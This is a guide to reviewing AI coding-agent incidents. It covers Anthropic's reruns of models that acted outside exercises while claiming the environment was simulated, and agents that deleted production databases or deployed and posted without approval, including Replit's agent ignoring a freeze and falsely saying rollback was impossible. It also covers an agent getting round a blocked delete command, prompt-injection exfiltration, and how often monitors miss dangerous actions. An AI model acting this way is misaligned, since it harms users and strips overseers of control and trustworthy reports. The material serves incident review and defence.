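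| Outcome measured | Change to the transcript | Share of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acts outside the exercise | None | About 45% |
| | Evidence that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 continues to engage the real company's system | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the business is years old | 67% |
| | A banner on the system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
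| | A firm note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| The internal model backs off within ten actions | None | 5.5% |
| | The company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| | A neutral sentence put into its reasoning | 14% |
| | A sentence in its reasoning saying the environment is real | 100% |

The Mythos 5 result was the strongest evidence against the July explanation. When the model was given evidence that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been driving those actions, they should have become rarer. The model did drop its original route when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

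Opus 4.7 behaved quite differently. It had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this didn't change its behavior, but signs that it lacked permission stopped most or all of the attack.

A single trajectory is only one of many an agent could have produced, and it can make the agent look better than it usually behaves. In its original trajectory, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which a reviewer would naturally take as a sign of good judgement. In 94.5% of reruns from the same point, it did not back off within the next ten actions.

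The neutral sentence served as a control. It was meant to carry no information about whether the environment was real, yet the rate rose from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text may have had some effect by itself. Without this control, an experimenter might have attributed the whole change seen with meaningful sentences to their content.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. The other two models showed similar results, so Anthropic suspected a momentum effect, in which a model continues partly because it has already started.

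The method's main weakness is that reruns from the middle of a bad session inherit everything the model has already done, so they can exaggerate how often the model would misbehave from a fresh start.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to interpret activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One describes the activations in a paragraph, and the other scores how closely they resemble those that usually come before a given word.

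Mythos 5's reasoning for 234 actions included an explicit statement that the environment was simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), the description contained a signal that the environment was real. Activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" was also slightly more common in sentences about a simulation, occurring at 11.6% of positions compared with 8.2% in a matched comparison. The descriptions for the internal model suggested at one point that it was building reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real.

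Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive. The descriptions are generated text, so they can be invented, and some have an innocent reading. "Building a justification", for example, may simply summarise an argument the model is writing for carrying on. Anthropic also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The company has withdrawn its claim that the model sincerely believed in the simulation, but it has not proved that the model knew otherwise.

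### Which of the four methods to trust

Anthropic trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. It also says it has the most confidence in results that compare one condition with another, such as the resampling. The comparisons seem the better guide for someone reviewing an incident, because Anthropic had to withdraw the explanation it got from reading the traces, and changing the evidence showed what was wrong with it.

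Anthropic assessed its own models and used other AI models to grade most of the outputs, so none of the results is independent, but METR is now investigating the same incidents.

Reasoning traces can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's offline monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the activity as simulated, and the company had accepted much the same reasoning in July. Human reviewers should therefore read the tool calls and results first and write down what they appear to show before opening the reasoning trace.

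### Repeating the session without access to the model's internals

A company that rents its model from a vendor can't examine activations, but it can repeat the session. In the renewal-price case, the reviewer wants to know why the agent continued past staging. A simple experiment goes like this:

1. Restore the code, instructions and data to their condition before the session. Replace production with a dummy service that records a deployment request and does nothing else, and give the agent no working credentials.
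2. Use the same model version and settings.
3. Decide what to count before starting. Here it is a request to deploy to production.
4. Run the unchanged session many times.
5. Change one detail and run it the same number of times, alternating between the two versions so that any change on the vendor's side affects both.

Reviewers can easily get the model version wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a safety feature had automatically switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8 before the deletion, so a replay with the model the developer originally chose would have tested the wrong model.

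The reviewer should choose which detail to change from the timeline or the agent's own explanation. They might add "stop before production" to the engineer's request, or remove a line in the project instructions that tells agents to finish by releasing their work. A version with a harmless edit of similar length is also worth running, for the reason Anthropic's neutral sentence suggests.

Suppose the agent deploys in 12 of 40 unchanged runs (30%) and in 3 of 40 runs with the added instruction (7.5%). The difference is 22.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 39 points. The instruction very probably helps, but 40 runs of each version are too few to tell whether it helps a little or a lot. If the agent instead deployed in 3 of 10 unchanged runs and 1 of 10 with the instruction, the interval would run from about −16 to 51 points, and the reviewer couldn't rule out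 that the instruction did nothing or made things worse.

A run of clean results is also easy to overrate. If the agent never deploys in n runs, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the agent never deploys without approval in 20 reruns, it could still be doing so about 14% of the time, or in one session out of seven. If the true rate were 1 in 100, there would be an 82% chance that 20 reruns would not show it at all. For rare actions, starting the reruns from the recorded step just before the decision is more practical. The results then apply only to that situation, and a reviewer learns much less about the agent in general from 40 reruns of one session than from one run of each of 40 different sessions.

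The copy may also change the agent's behaviour. Anthropic built simulated versions of its incidents, in which Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A coding agent that notices a dummy deployment service might deploy more freely than in the real system. The reviewer should search the reasoning traces for signs that the agent noticed the simulation and report how many runs contained them.

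The finding in the review could then read: "In a copy of our systems, the agent deployed without approval in 12 of 40 runs. When instructed to stop before production, it still deployed without approval in 3 of 40 runs. The difference is probably between 5 and 39 percentage points. In two runs from each group, the agent mentioned that the environment looked like a test." The numbers would let a manager see how much the finding depends on a small sample.

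The same experiment could test the PocketOS agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A reviewer could rerun the session from just before the deletion request, with the volume clearly labelled as production in half the runs. If the agent almost never deleted the labelled volume, the guess would be a plausible cause and the missing label a contributing factor. If it deleted the volume equally often with and without the label, its explanation, like Mythos 5's talk of a simulation, would be of little use to the reviewer.

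## Finding the causes and settling responsibility

Rerunning a session can show that one detail changed what the agent did, but most incidents have several such details. The reviewer has to decide which ones count as causes and who should have dealt with each. Companies often settle both questions at once by naming a "root cause", such as a careless engineer or a rogue agent, before anyone has checked what else would have prevented the incident.

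### Sorting the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups, including system factors and contextual factors. System factors come with the agent wherever it runs and include its training data, the feedback it learned from, its training methods, its system prompt and its scaffolding (the software that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could get.

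The third group, cognitive errors, covers faults in how the agent handled the job. Ezell and colleagues list four kinds, any of which could explain the renewal-price deployment.

| Error | How it could have led to the release |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent overlooked a line in the project instructions saying that releases need approval |
| Understanding | It read the staging tool's message "ready for production" as an approval |
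| Decision | It took "prepare a change" to include releasing the change |
| Execution | It meant to install the code in staging again but named production in the command |

These errors need different fixes. Rewording the staging tool's message would help with the second but not the fourth. Ezell and colleagues use the labels to describe visible faults in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does. They also treat these errors as consequences of the other two groups, so a review that ends with "the agent misunderstood" is incomplete.

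Errors of understanding and errors of decision are the hardest to tell apart. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by emailing hidden instructions. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They wanted the reasoning traces to settle the question. But Anthropic had the traces for break-ins involving its own models and still had to withdraw its claim that the models had sincerely misunderstood, so a reviewer may have to leave the question open.

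### Two older approaches

The framework borrows from aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann published in 2000. HFACS classifies the causes of an accident at four levels:

- unsafe acts, such as a slip in a practised skill
- preconditions for those acts, such as the physical environment
- unsafe supervision, such as planning an operation that was inappropriate from the start
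- organisational influences, such as the company's procedures

The upper two levels of HFACS require a reviewer to look beyond the cockpit. The agent framework by Ezell and colleagues mostly leaves them out. It lists excessive access to tools as a contextual factor, but has no entry for the manager who granted the access or for a supervisor who approved a bad command. A company that uses the framework should add both levels.

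Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, starts a review with the controls that should have prevented the loss. In her approach, the reviewer draws a diagram showing who or what controlled each part of the system, what instructions passed down and what information came back. The reviewer then asks why each control failed and why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Leveson pays particular attention to each controller's picture of the system, because a person or a program can act sensibly on an outdated picture.

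HFACS is quicker to use, and its fixed categories make many events easier to compare. But a reviewer can fill in all four levels without explaining anything. Leveson's approach explains more but takes longer and has no obvious stopping point. For a company with dozens of near misses and a few serious incidents, it seems sensible to label every event with HFACS and save the full analysis of controls for the serious ones.

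### The DataTalks.Club loss

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. One evening in February 2026 he lost the live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes what happened, and he adds details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

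Grigorev managed the course platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to configuration files. Terraform uses a state file to record what it has built. He wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud and decided to add it to the same Terraform setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His coding agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it.

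At about 10 pm on 26 February, the agent began the deployment. Terraform planned to create about 100 resources, but Grigorev expected five or six. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record that the course platform existed. The agent was running without permission prompts and had already started creating duplicates when Grigorev stopped it.

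Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder from his other laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as a simpler way to finish. Grigorev thought the file listed only duplicates, so he let the command run. It deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the database's automatic backups.

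Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev hadn't known about and couldn't see in his own account, and they restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Until then, he didn't know whether the older courses' data could be recovered. On the scale used for near misses, the event rated 2 for actual harm and 3 for the worst credible harm, with the difference due to the snapshot.

Grigorev's two accounts differ on two points that matter for finding the cause. In the post, the agent writes "I cannot do it" before proposing the destroy command, which suggests that something had blocked the slower method. In the interview, he says the agent called deleting resources one by one "boring". He also says there that he explicitly told it not to touch production and to show him a list first, which the post doesn't mention. Either the agent disobeyed that order, or he never gave it and the task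 was partly unclear. The trajectory would settle both points, but Grigorev hasn't published it.

### Testing each factor by removing it

A reviewer can test each factor by tracing what would have happened without it. Some factors were necessary for the loss, while others only made it worse. These judgements are based on Grigorev's accounts.

| Factor | Kind | If it had been absent |
|---|---|---|
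| The new website shared the platform's Terraform setup | Organisational | Prevented: a new project would correctly have started with an empty state file |
| The state file was on the old laptop | Contextual (information) | Prevented: there would have been no duplicates to clean up |
| The agent ran without permission prompts | Supervision | Possibly prevented: Grigorev might have refused the plan for 100 resources |
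| The agent replaced the state file | Cognitive (execution) | Prevented: the destroy command would have reached only the duplicates |
| The agent chose a command that deletes everything listed | Cognitive (decision) | Prevented, if it had continued with the slower method |
| Grigorev let the command run | Supervision | Prevented |
| The database had no deletion protection | Contextual (tools) | Less damage at least: the database would have survived |
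| The backups depended on the database | Contextual (tools) | Less damage: he could have started restoring the data that night |

The seventh row depends on which protection he had used. Amazon's setting protects only the database, so the command could still have deleted the servers. Terraform's own setting rejects any plan that would destroy the protected resource, so it would have stopped the whole command.

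The table has no system factors because no public information shows whether Claude's training made it prefer the broad command. Rerunning the session repeatedly from just before Claude chose that command would show how often it makes the same choice, but only Anthropic could investigate the training.

A reviewer using Leveson's approach would notice how many controls were present. The agent had given good advice, the plan had shown an absurd number, and Grigorev was watching when the last command ran. He approved it because he misunderstood the state file. Terraform could have exposed the mistake, since it normally lists what it will destroy and asks for confirmation, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

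An HFACS analysis would highlight that it was late and that he was moving files between two computers while the agent worked. He was also his own supervisor and management, so nobody else was there to question the shared setup.

### Why one root cause misleads

Correcting any one of at least five factors in the table would have prevented the loss, so a reviewer who names a single root cause is choosing among several. Fortune (2026) chose the setup mistake on the new laptop, which it says "confused the automation about what was 'real'".

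The missing file started the sequence, but if it had stayed missing, `terraform destroy` would have deleted only the duplicates. The platform became vulnerable when the correct file arrived and Terraform could again identify the production resources. Someone who read only that the missing file was the root cause might conclude that restoring it sooner would always have been safer.

When deciding what to fix, factors that could contribute to many different accidents deserve more attention than the one that happened to come first, which here was the missing state file. Grigorev now stores that file in Amazon's cloud, so this sequence is unlikely to recur, but an agent with an intact state file could have run the same destroy command.

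Sometimes no single faulty change caused the incident. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model overly flattering. OpenAI wrote that its changes to training had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. Reversing any one of them might or might not have fixed it.

The removal test can fail in the opposite direction if the agent has another way to do the same thing. Grigorev describes seeing a post about someone who had blocked `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files and folders, only for a coding agent to write a Python script that deleted them. Removing the agent's permission to delete those files would have prevented this, even though blocking the command did not. The anecdote is second-hand, but it shows why the reviewer must ask what the agent would probably have done instead.

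### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

In December 2025, an Amazon system went down while engineers were using Kiro, a coding agent the company also sells to customers. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let Kiro make changes and the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported a second outage, and a senior employee at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, called the two "small but entirely foreseeable".

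In a public statement on 20 February, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role (a set of permissions) had been misconfigured, which could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

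The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial was therefore about which division had the outage, but a reader could easily have thought it meant there was no second outage.

The accounts don't contradict each other on the central point. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. An engineer's role could have had overly broad permissions, and the agent could have used them to delete something an engineer would have left alone. In that case, both the permissions and the agent's choice were contributing factors.

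### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon's argument is correct about what was possible, because an engineer or an ordinary script with enough access can also delete an environment. Google's disk-erasing automation did something similar on a larger scale without any AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a much more serious 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software.

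But Amazon went further, telling the press that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". That would be true only if an engineer or script doing the same job with the same role had been about as likely to delete the environment. The chance of an outage of this kind has two parts:

P(outage) = P(role is too broad) × P(deletion, given that role)

Amazon's explanation covers the first part, and the Financial Times' sources mostly described the second. Suppose a company does 1,000 maintenance jobs under a role that is too broad, and engineers working by hand would delete the environment in 1 job while agents would do so in 10. Correcting the role would prevent the outage in every case. But giving the work to agents while the role is too broad makes outages ten times as common, so the agent's involvement is hardly a coincidence.

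The numbers are invented, and the real difference could be smaller or favour the agent. Amazon hasn't published the rates, and neither it nor the newspaper's sources gave the evidence needed to estimate them. The company could gather some of that evidence by having the agent repeat the December job many times in a copy of the system, with the same role, and by checking how its own engineers had handled similar jobs.

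Amazon's explanation also doesn't cover why Kiro's authorisation step failed to stop the deletion. The company told the press that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". The broad permissions explain why the deletion could succeed, but they are a separate control from the authorisation step. The engineer may have approved the deletion, which would be a failure of supervision like Grigorev's. Or somebody may have switched the requests off, possibly through a setting that a whole team used.

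Even if access was the main cause, "user error" is a doubtful name for it. One person's mistake in setting up a role may have caused the outage, but Amazon decided how many people had to check that person's work. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the outage.

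On 11 March (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*), Amazon issued a second correction, this time about several outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of them had involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If better advice would have prevented the outage, the advice was a contributing factor. So were the wiki and the systems that, by Amazon's own account, let the mistake spread further than it should have.

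### Meta's wrong advice

A very similar case at Meta became public in March 2026. The Information reported, citing internal communications and an incident report, that an engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours some staff could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see.

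The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, but Information Age calls SEV1 the highest. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". She also said the event would not have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had "known better, or did other checks". The post carried a disclaimer, and the employee's reply showed they knew they were talking to a bot.

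The statement about the engineer is probably true, but other changes would have worked too.

| If this had been different | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who asked for it | Possibly prevented, if that engineer had spotted the error |
| The advice had been correct | No exposure, but still an unapproved post |
| The employee had tested the advice first | Prevented, if the test covered who could see the data |
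| The system had rejected a change that opened data to unauthorised staff | Prevented |
| An alert had reported the change at once | Less damage |

The agent posted to a forum without approval. Posting is a tool call, so it is misleading to say that the agent took no action. The post was harmless by itself, so a reviewer who looked only for technical changes would have missed it, but it gave wrong advice to someone who could act on it. The Verge points out that a person could also have posted bad advice but might have tested it first.

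The fourth row deserves the most attention because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting bad advice. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says that Meta's internal report mentioned further, unspecified issues. The public explanation, which focused on one engineer's lack of checks, was therefore narrower than the company's findings.

### Who is responsible for what

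The removal test identifies causes, but it doesn't show who should answer for them. Even when an agent is a cause, it can't pay compensation or take on a corrective action, so responsibility has to go to the people and companies that could have changed each factor. They often have reasons to prefer different explanations.

| Party | What it could have changed | Explanation that suits it |
|---|---|---|
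| Operator, the person running the session | The request, the approvals and when to stop | The agent behaved unpredictably |
| Employer | Permissions, deadlines, training and required reviews | The operator made a mistake |
| Tool maker | Default settings, warnings, approval prompts and logs | The customer chose unsafe settings |
| Model developer | How readily the model takes risky shortcuts or exceeds a request | The tool or its instructions were at fault |

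Others may belong on the list, such as the cloud provider in the PocketOS deletion. The explanations in the right-hand column can all be true of the same event, so a reviewer shouldn't dismiss one just because it is convenient.

Grigorev was both operator and employer, which made his case unusually simple. He wrote that the incident was his fault, and said in the interview that he didn't blame Claude. He was also frank about the process that had let the agent reach production. Few employees could safely be that candid about a mistake their company might prefer to call user error.

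Amazon was the employer, the maker of Kiro and the provider of the cloud service that failed. GeekWire notes that Amazon sells agents to its customers, which made a story about AI causing outages particularly unwelcome. The anonymous employees may also have had an interest in blaming the tool, since that would protect the engineers who used it. An internal review of such a case should include someone who doesn't work on the product and doesn't report to the people who do.

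Outsiders can't easily check these reviews. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings and mostly keep their internal methods private. Amazon says it reviews operational failures together, whatever their effect on customers, through a process called Correction of Error. This process may well have produced a fuller account of the December outage than the public statement.

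### What blameless means here

Blameless review protects individuals. Customers can still hold a tool maker responsible for unsafe default settings, and others can still question a company about its decisions. Companies don't need the same protection as a frightened engineer, although they may need to keep some details confidential.

Amazon and Meta both came close to reversing this principle by publicly blaming employees and saying much less about their own controls. Neither company named anyone, but colleagues could probably identify the engineer in each case. Other staff may be less willing to report the next near miss as a result.

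Safety investigators use the substitution test to check whether an individual is to blame. They ask whether another competent person with the same information, tools and time pressure would probably have done the same. If so, replacing or retraining the person involved will do little to prevent a repeat.

Grigorev's choice to run an agent without permission prompts was common. Information Age cites an Anthropic study in which about 20% of new Claude Code users let the agent approve all its own actions, rising to more than 40% as users gained experience. The choice was unsafe, but only criticizing him wouldn't address why so many people make it.

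The same test applies to Amazon's argument about Kiro. If engineers given the same job and role would usually have deleted the environment, a reviewer can learn little about the agent from its choice. If they almost never would have, the company needs to consider why it let an agent make the decision.

### When "the agent did it" hides a decision

"The agent deleted the database" may be accurate, but it doesn't identify the person who decided to let an agent do that. According to Engadget, Amazon's management had set a goal for 80% of employees to use Kiro every week and was tracking adoption closely. A reviewer should ask whether that goal led engineers to use the agent for jobs they would otherwise have done by hand, though nobody has shown that it led to the December outage.

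Pressure of this kind seems to be common. Information Age reports that a survey of 2,000 AI decision-makers by Delinea, a security company, found that 90% of organisations were pressing their IT staff to relax security controls so that agents could work unimpeded. Delinea sells access-control products, so it benefits from an alarming figure. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget more cautiously that developers under strain to deliver faster sometimes give AI "a bit too much latitude".

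A reviewer can look for the management decisions behind an event by asking:

- Who gave the agent this access, and for what purpose?
- Who switched off or reduced the approvals, and did other teams do the same?
- Did a deadline, cost target or adoption goal affect how people used the agent?
- Had anyone warned about this, and who heard the warning?
- Who accepted the remaining risk, and did they write it down?

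The fourth question would be especially useful in the Kiro case, because if a senior employee considered the outages foreseeable, somebody may have raised the problem earlier. In Grigorev's case the agent itself gave the warning, which would probably still be in the trajectory.

A manager can accept a risk for good reasons. After the incident, Grigorev decided to keep both projects in one Amazon account because he runs them alone and separate accounts would mean more work. He said he would separate development from production completely if he had a team for each service. He understood the risk and had made backups that don't depend on the database.

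In the renewal-price case, "the agent deployed without approval" would be a weak finding because it leaves out why the agent could do so. If the reviewer asks the questions above and learns how the agent got the engineer's credentials, the finding could read: "The agent released the change using the engineer's credentials. In January the platform team let agents borrow engineers' credentials because setting up separate ones would have delayed the project by two weeks. Nobody recorded who had accepted the risk. The head of platform is now responsible for deciding whether to continue this practice." This finding identifies the decision that gave the agent access and makes someone responsible for reviewing it, without calling anyone careless.

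## Making changes and testing whether they work

The head of platform in the renewal-price case now has to decide what to do about the borrowed credentials. The company could tell its agents not to deploy, ask engineers to approve each deployment, or take the access away. Only the last of these works regardless of how the agent or the engineers behave next time.

### Ranking the possible changes

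The table begins with the change that relies most on good behaviour.

| Change | What still has to go right | Main cost | Effect on the renewal-price release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The agent follows it every time | Almost none | Makes it less likely |
| Approval prompt | The engineer reads it | Interruptions | Stops it if she notices that the command names production |
| Automated monitor | The monitor recognises that nobody approved the action | Some legitimate work blocked | Stops it, unless the monitor takes her request as permission |
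| Narrower permissions | Somebody sets them correctly | Engineers do more steps themselves | Stops it |
| Separate environments | No credential for one works in the other | Duplicate systems and less realistic tests | Stops it |
| Recoverable deletion | Somebody notices before the old copy expires | Storage | Allows a rollback, but can't reverse charges to customers |

Recoverable deletion comes last because it still helps after the agent, the engineer and the monitor have all failed, although it does not help against a leak.

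A company can start with a fix higher in the table. An instruction takes a minute to write and gives some protection during the weeks it may take to set up separate credentials. But the review may end there because the instruction was so easy. Railways responding to near-miss reports made administrative changes almost three times as often as engineering ones, probably in part because of cost.

### Replit's code freeze

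Replit's platform lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app in July 2025 when he declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent kept changing code and then deleted the production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

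The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit had no setting to enforce it, and the agent had direct access to the live database during development. Lemkin hadn't realised that the development version of his app and the live one shared a database.

SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, which may explain why it wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within 72 hours.

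| Change | What it would have done | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Kept the agent away from live data | Unwanted code changes during a freeze |
| Easier rollback of code and databases | Made recovery quicker | Somebody has to know that a rollback is possible |
| Documentation for the agent to consult | Made the false answer less likely | The agent can still misread or ignore it |
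| A planning-only mode | Let Lemkin discuss the app without risking changes | He would have had to stay in that mode |

Only the separate databases would have protected the data from an agent that ignored eleven warnings. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the separation would prevent such a deletion "categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database and published apps normally use another. A customer can check the separation by having the agent add a dummy record and then looking for it in the live app.

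Separating development data from live data has drawbacks. Development data may consist of test accounts and incomplete content, so an app can pass its tests and then fail on a real customer's record. The agent also can't correct live data directly, and some users will miss having it do so.

None of the four changes fully enforces a freeze. SaaStr makes this point about the planning mode. A company that needs full enforcement could remove the agent's write access to the code repository during the freeze. The agent could still read code and suggest changes, but the freeze would not depend on it following the warning.

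### What the approval rate can and cannot prove

Approval prompts are a common remedy because they seem to put a person in charge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts; an earlier figure was 93%.

A 93% approval rate suggests people are clicking without reading, but it doesn't prove it. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and refuse 70. If those 70 were the only bad requests, the users made no mistakes. If 200 were bad, they approved at least 130 bad ones. The approval rate is 93% in both cases, so a reviewer also needs to know how many requests were bad.

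Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently object when they read what they are asked to approve, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and most permission requests are probably for routine commands.

In an experiment, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

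This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But it comes from the company that makes auto mode, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. An engineer protecting her own production database would probably do better than 13.6%, though the experiment can't show how much better.

The results also show that a prompt might add little to an automated check. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them. Requiring both approvals for every command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so people seem to have missed many of the same commands as the classifier.

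### Fewer and better prompts

A sandbox is a restricted space in which an agent can work without asking for permission. In Claude Code's version, the agent can write files inside its project but has no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Fewer interruptions should help developers concentrate, but the figure doesn't measure accidents. Even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands.

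Adding permission prompts after an incident can also backfire. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A company that responds to a near miss with more prompts should check a month later how many people have switched them off.

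A prompt also tends to show the command instead of its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what it did. In one test, the user asked an agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed it because the user had requested that exact command, but the report showed the source code disappearing. In another test, a database update also dropped three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB.

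In these tests, collecting the extra evidence in a sandbox added only about half a second to each command that the approver allowed, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. These figures are for an automated approver. A person would take longer, but she could at least read a short list of changed files.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. This advice is compatible with its experiment if the review is very different from a pop-up in the middle of a session. A company could require human approval only for production deployments and permanent deletions, show the approver the effects, and send the request to someone who isn't running the session. It could then repeat the experiment on a small scale by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request and counting refusals. Staff should know that such tests happen, and managers shouldn't see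 individual results.

### How well automated checks do

The test on 52 of Anthropic's own overeager actions is only one of several, and their results differ widely.

| Test of auto mode | Share of dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | 83% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 89% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 93% |
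| 142 unsafe actions following ambiguous requests | 19% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They built 128 scenarios around four routine jobs, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, and deliberately left it unclear how much the user had authorised. Claude Code took 253 actions. An AI judge, with some human checking, classed 142 of them as unsafe, and auto mode missed 81% of those.

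This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check because version control makes them easy to review. The classifier still missed about 70% of the unsafe actions that did reach it. Ji and colleagues tested the version available in April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, so a new test could well show a better result.

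For a company whose near misses come from vague requests, the low figure is probably more relevant. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's request. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't mentioned overwriting the branch's history. "Prepare a change" could cause the same mistake in the renewal-price case, even though auto mode's default rules list production deployments as actions to block.

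The main drawback is that the classifier blocks some safe actions. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and the agent could usually find another way. In the ambiguous scenarios, it blocked about 20% of the safe actions. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, but developers who choose the feature may already have been more productive.

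A software update can undo a decision about approvals without anyone noticing. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. If a review concludes that engineers must approve certain actions themselves, an administrator should fix the permission mode for the whole organisation and check it again after updates.

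### Limiting what the agent can reach

Narrower permissions can make an agent less useful, and published test scores don't show by how much. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Permission Denied* that coding benchmarks usually run agents with full control of the machine and unrestricted internet access. A company should record how many ordinary tasks its agents finish before and after a restriction. If an agent with read-only access to the database can still do 95% of its work, an engineer can make the remaining database changes herself.

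Permissions can also allow more than they appear to. Anthropic let its desktop agent Cowork contact Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. Instructions hidden in a file then led the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic had approved the destination without considering everything an agent could do there. It now also checks whose credentials each request uses.

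Separate environments fail in a similar way if one contains a credential that works in the other. The PocketOS agent was reportedly working in staging when it found a token that could delete a production volume. After separating staging from production, an engineer should search the staging machines for any credentials that work in production.

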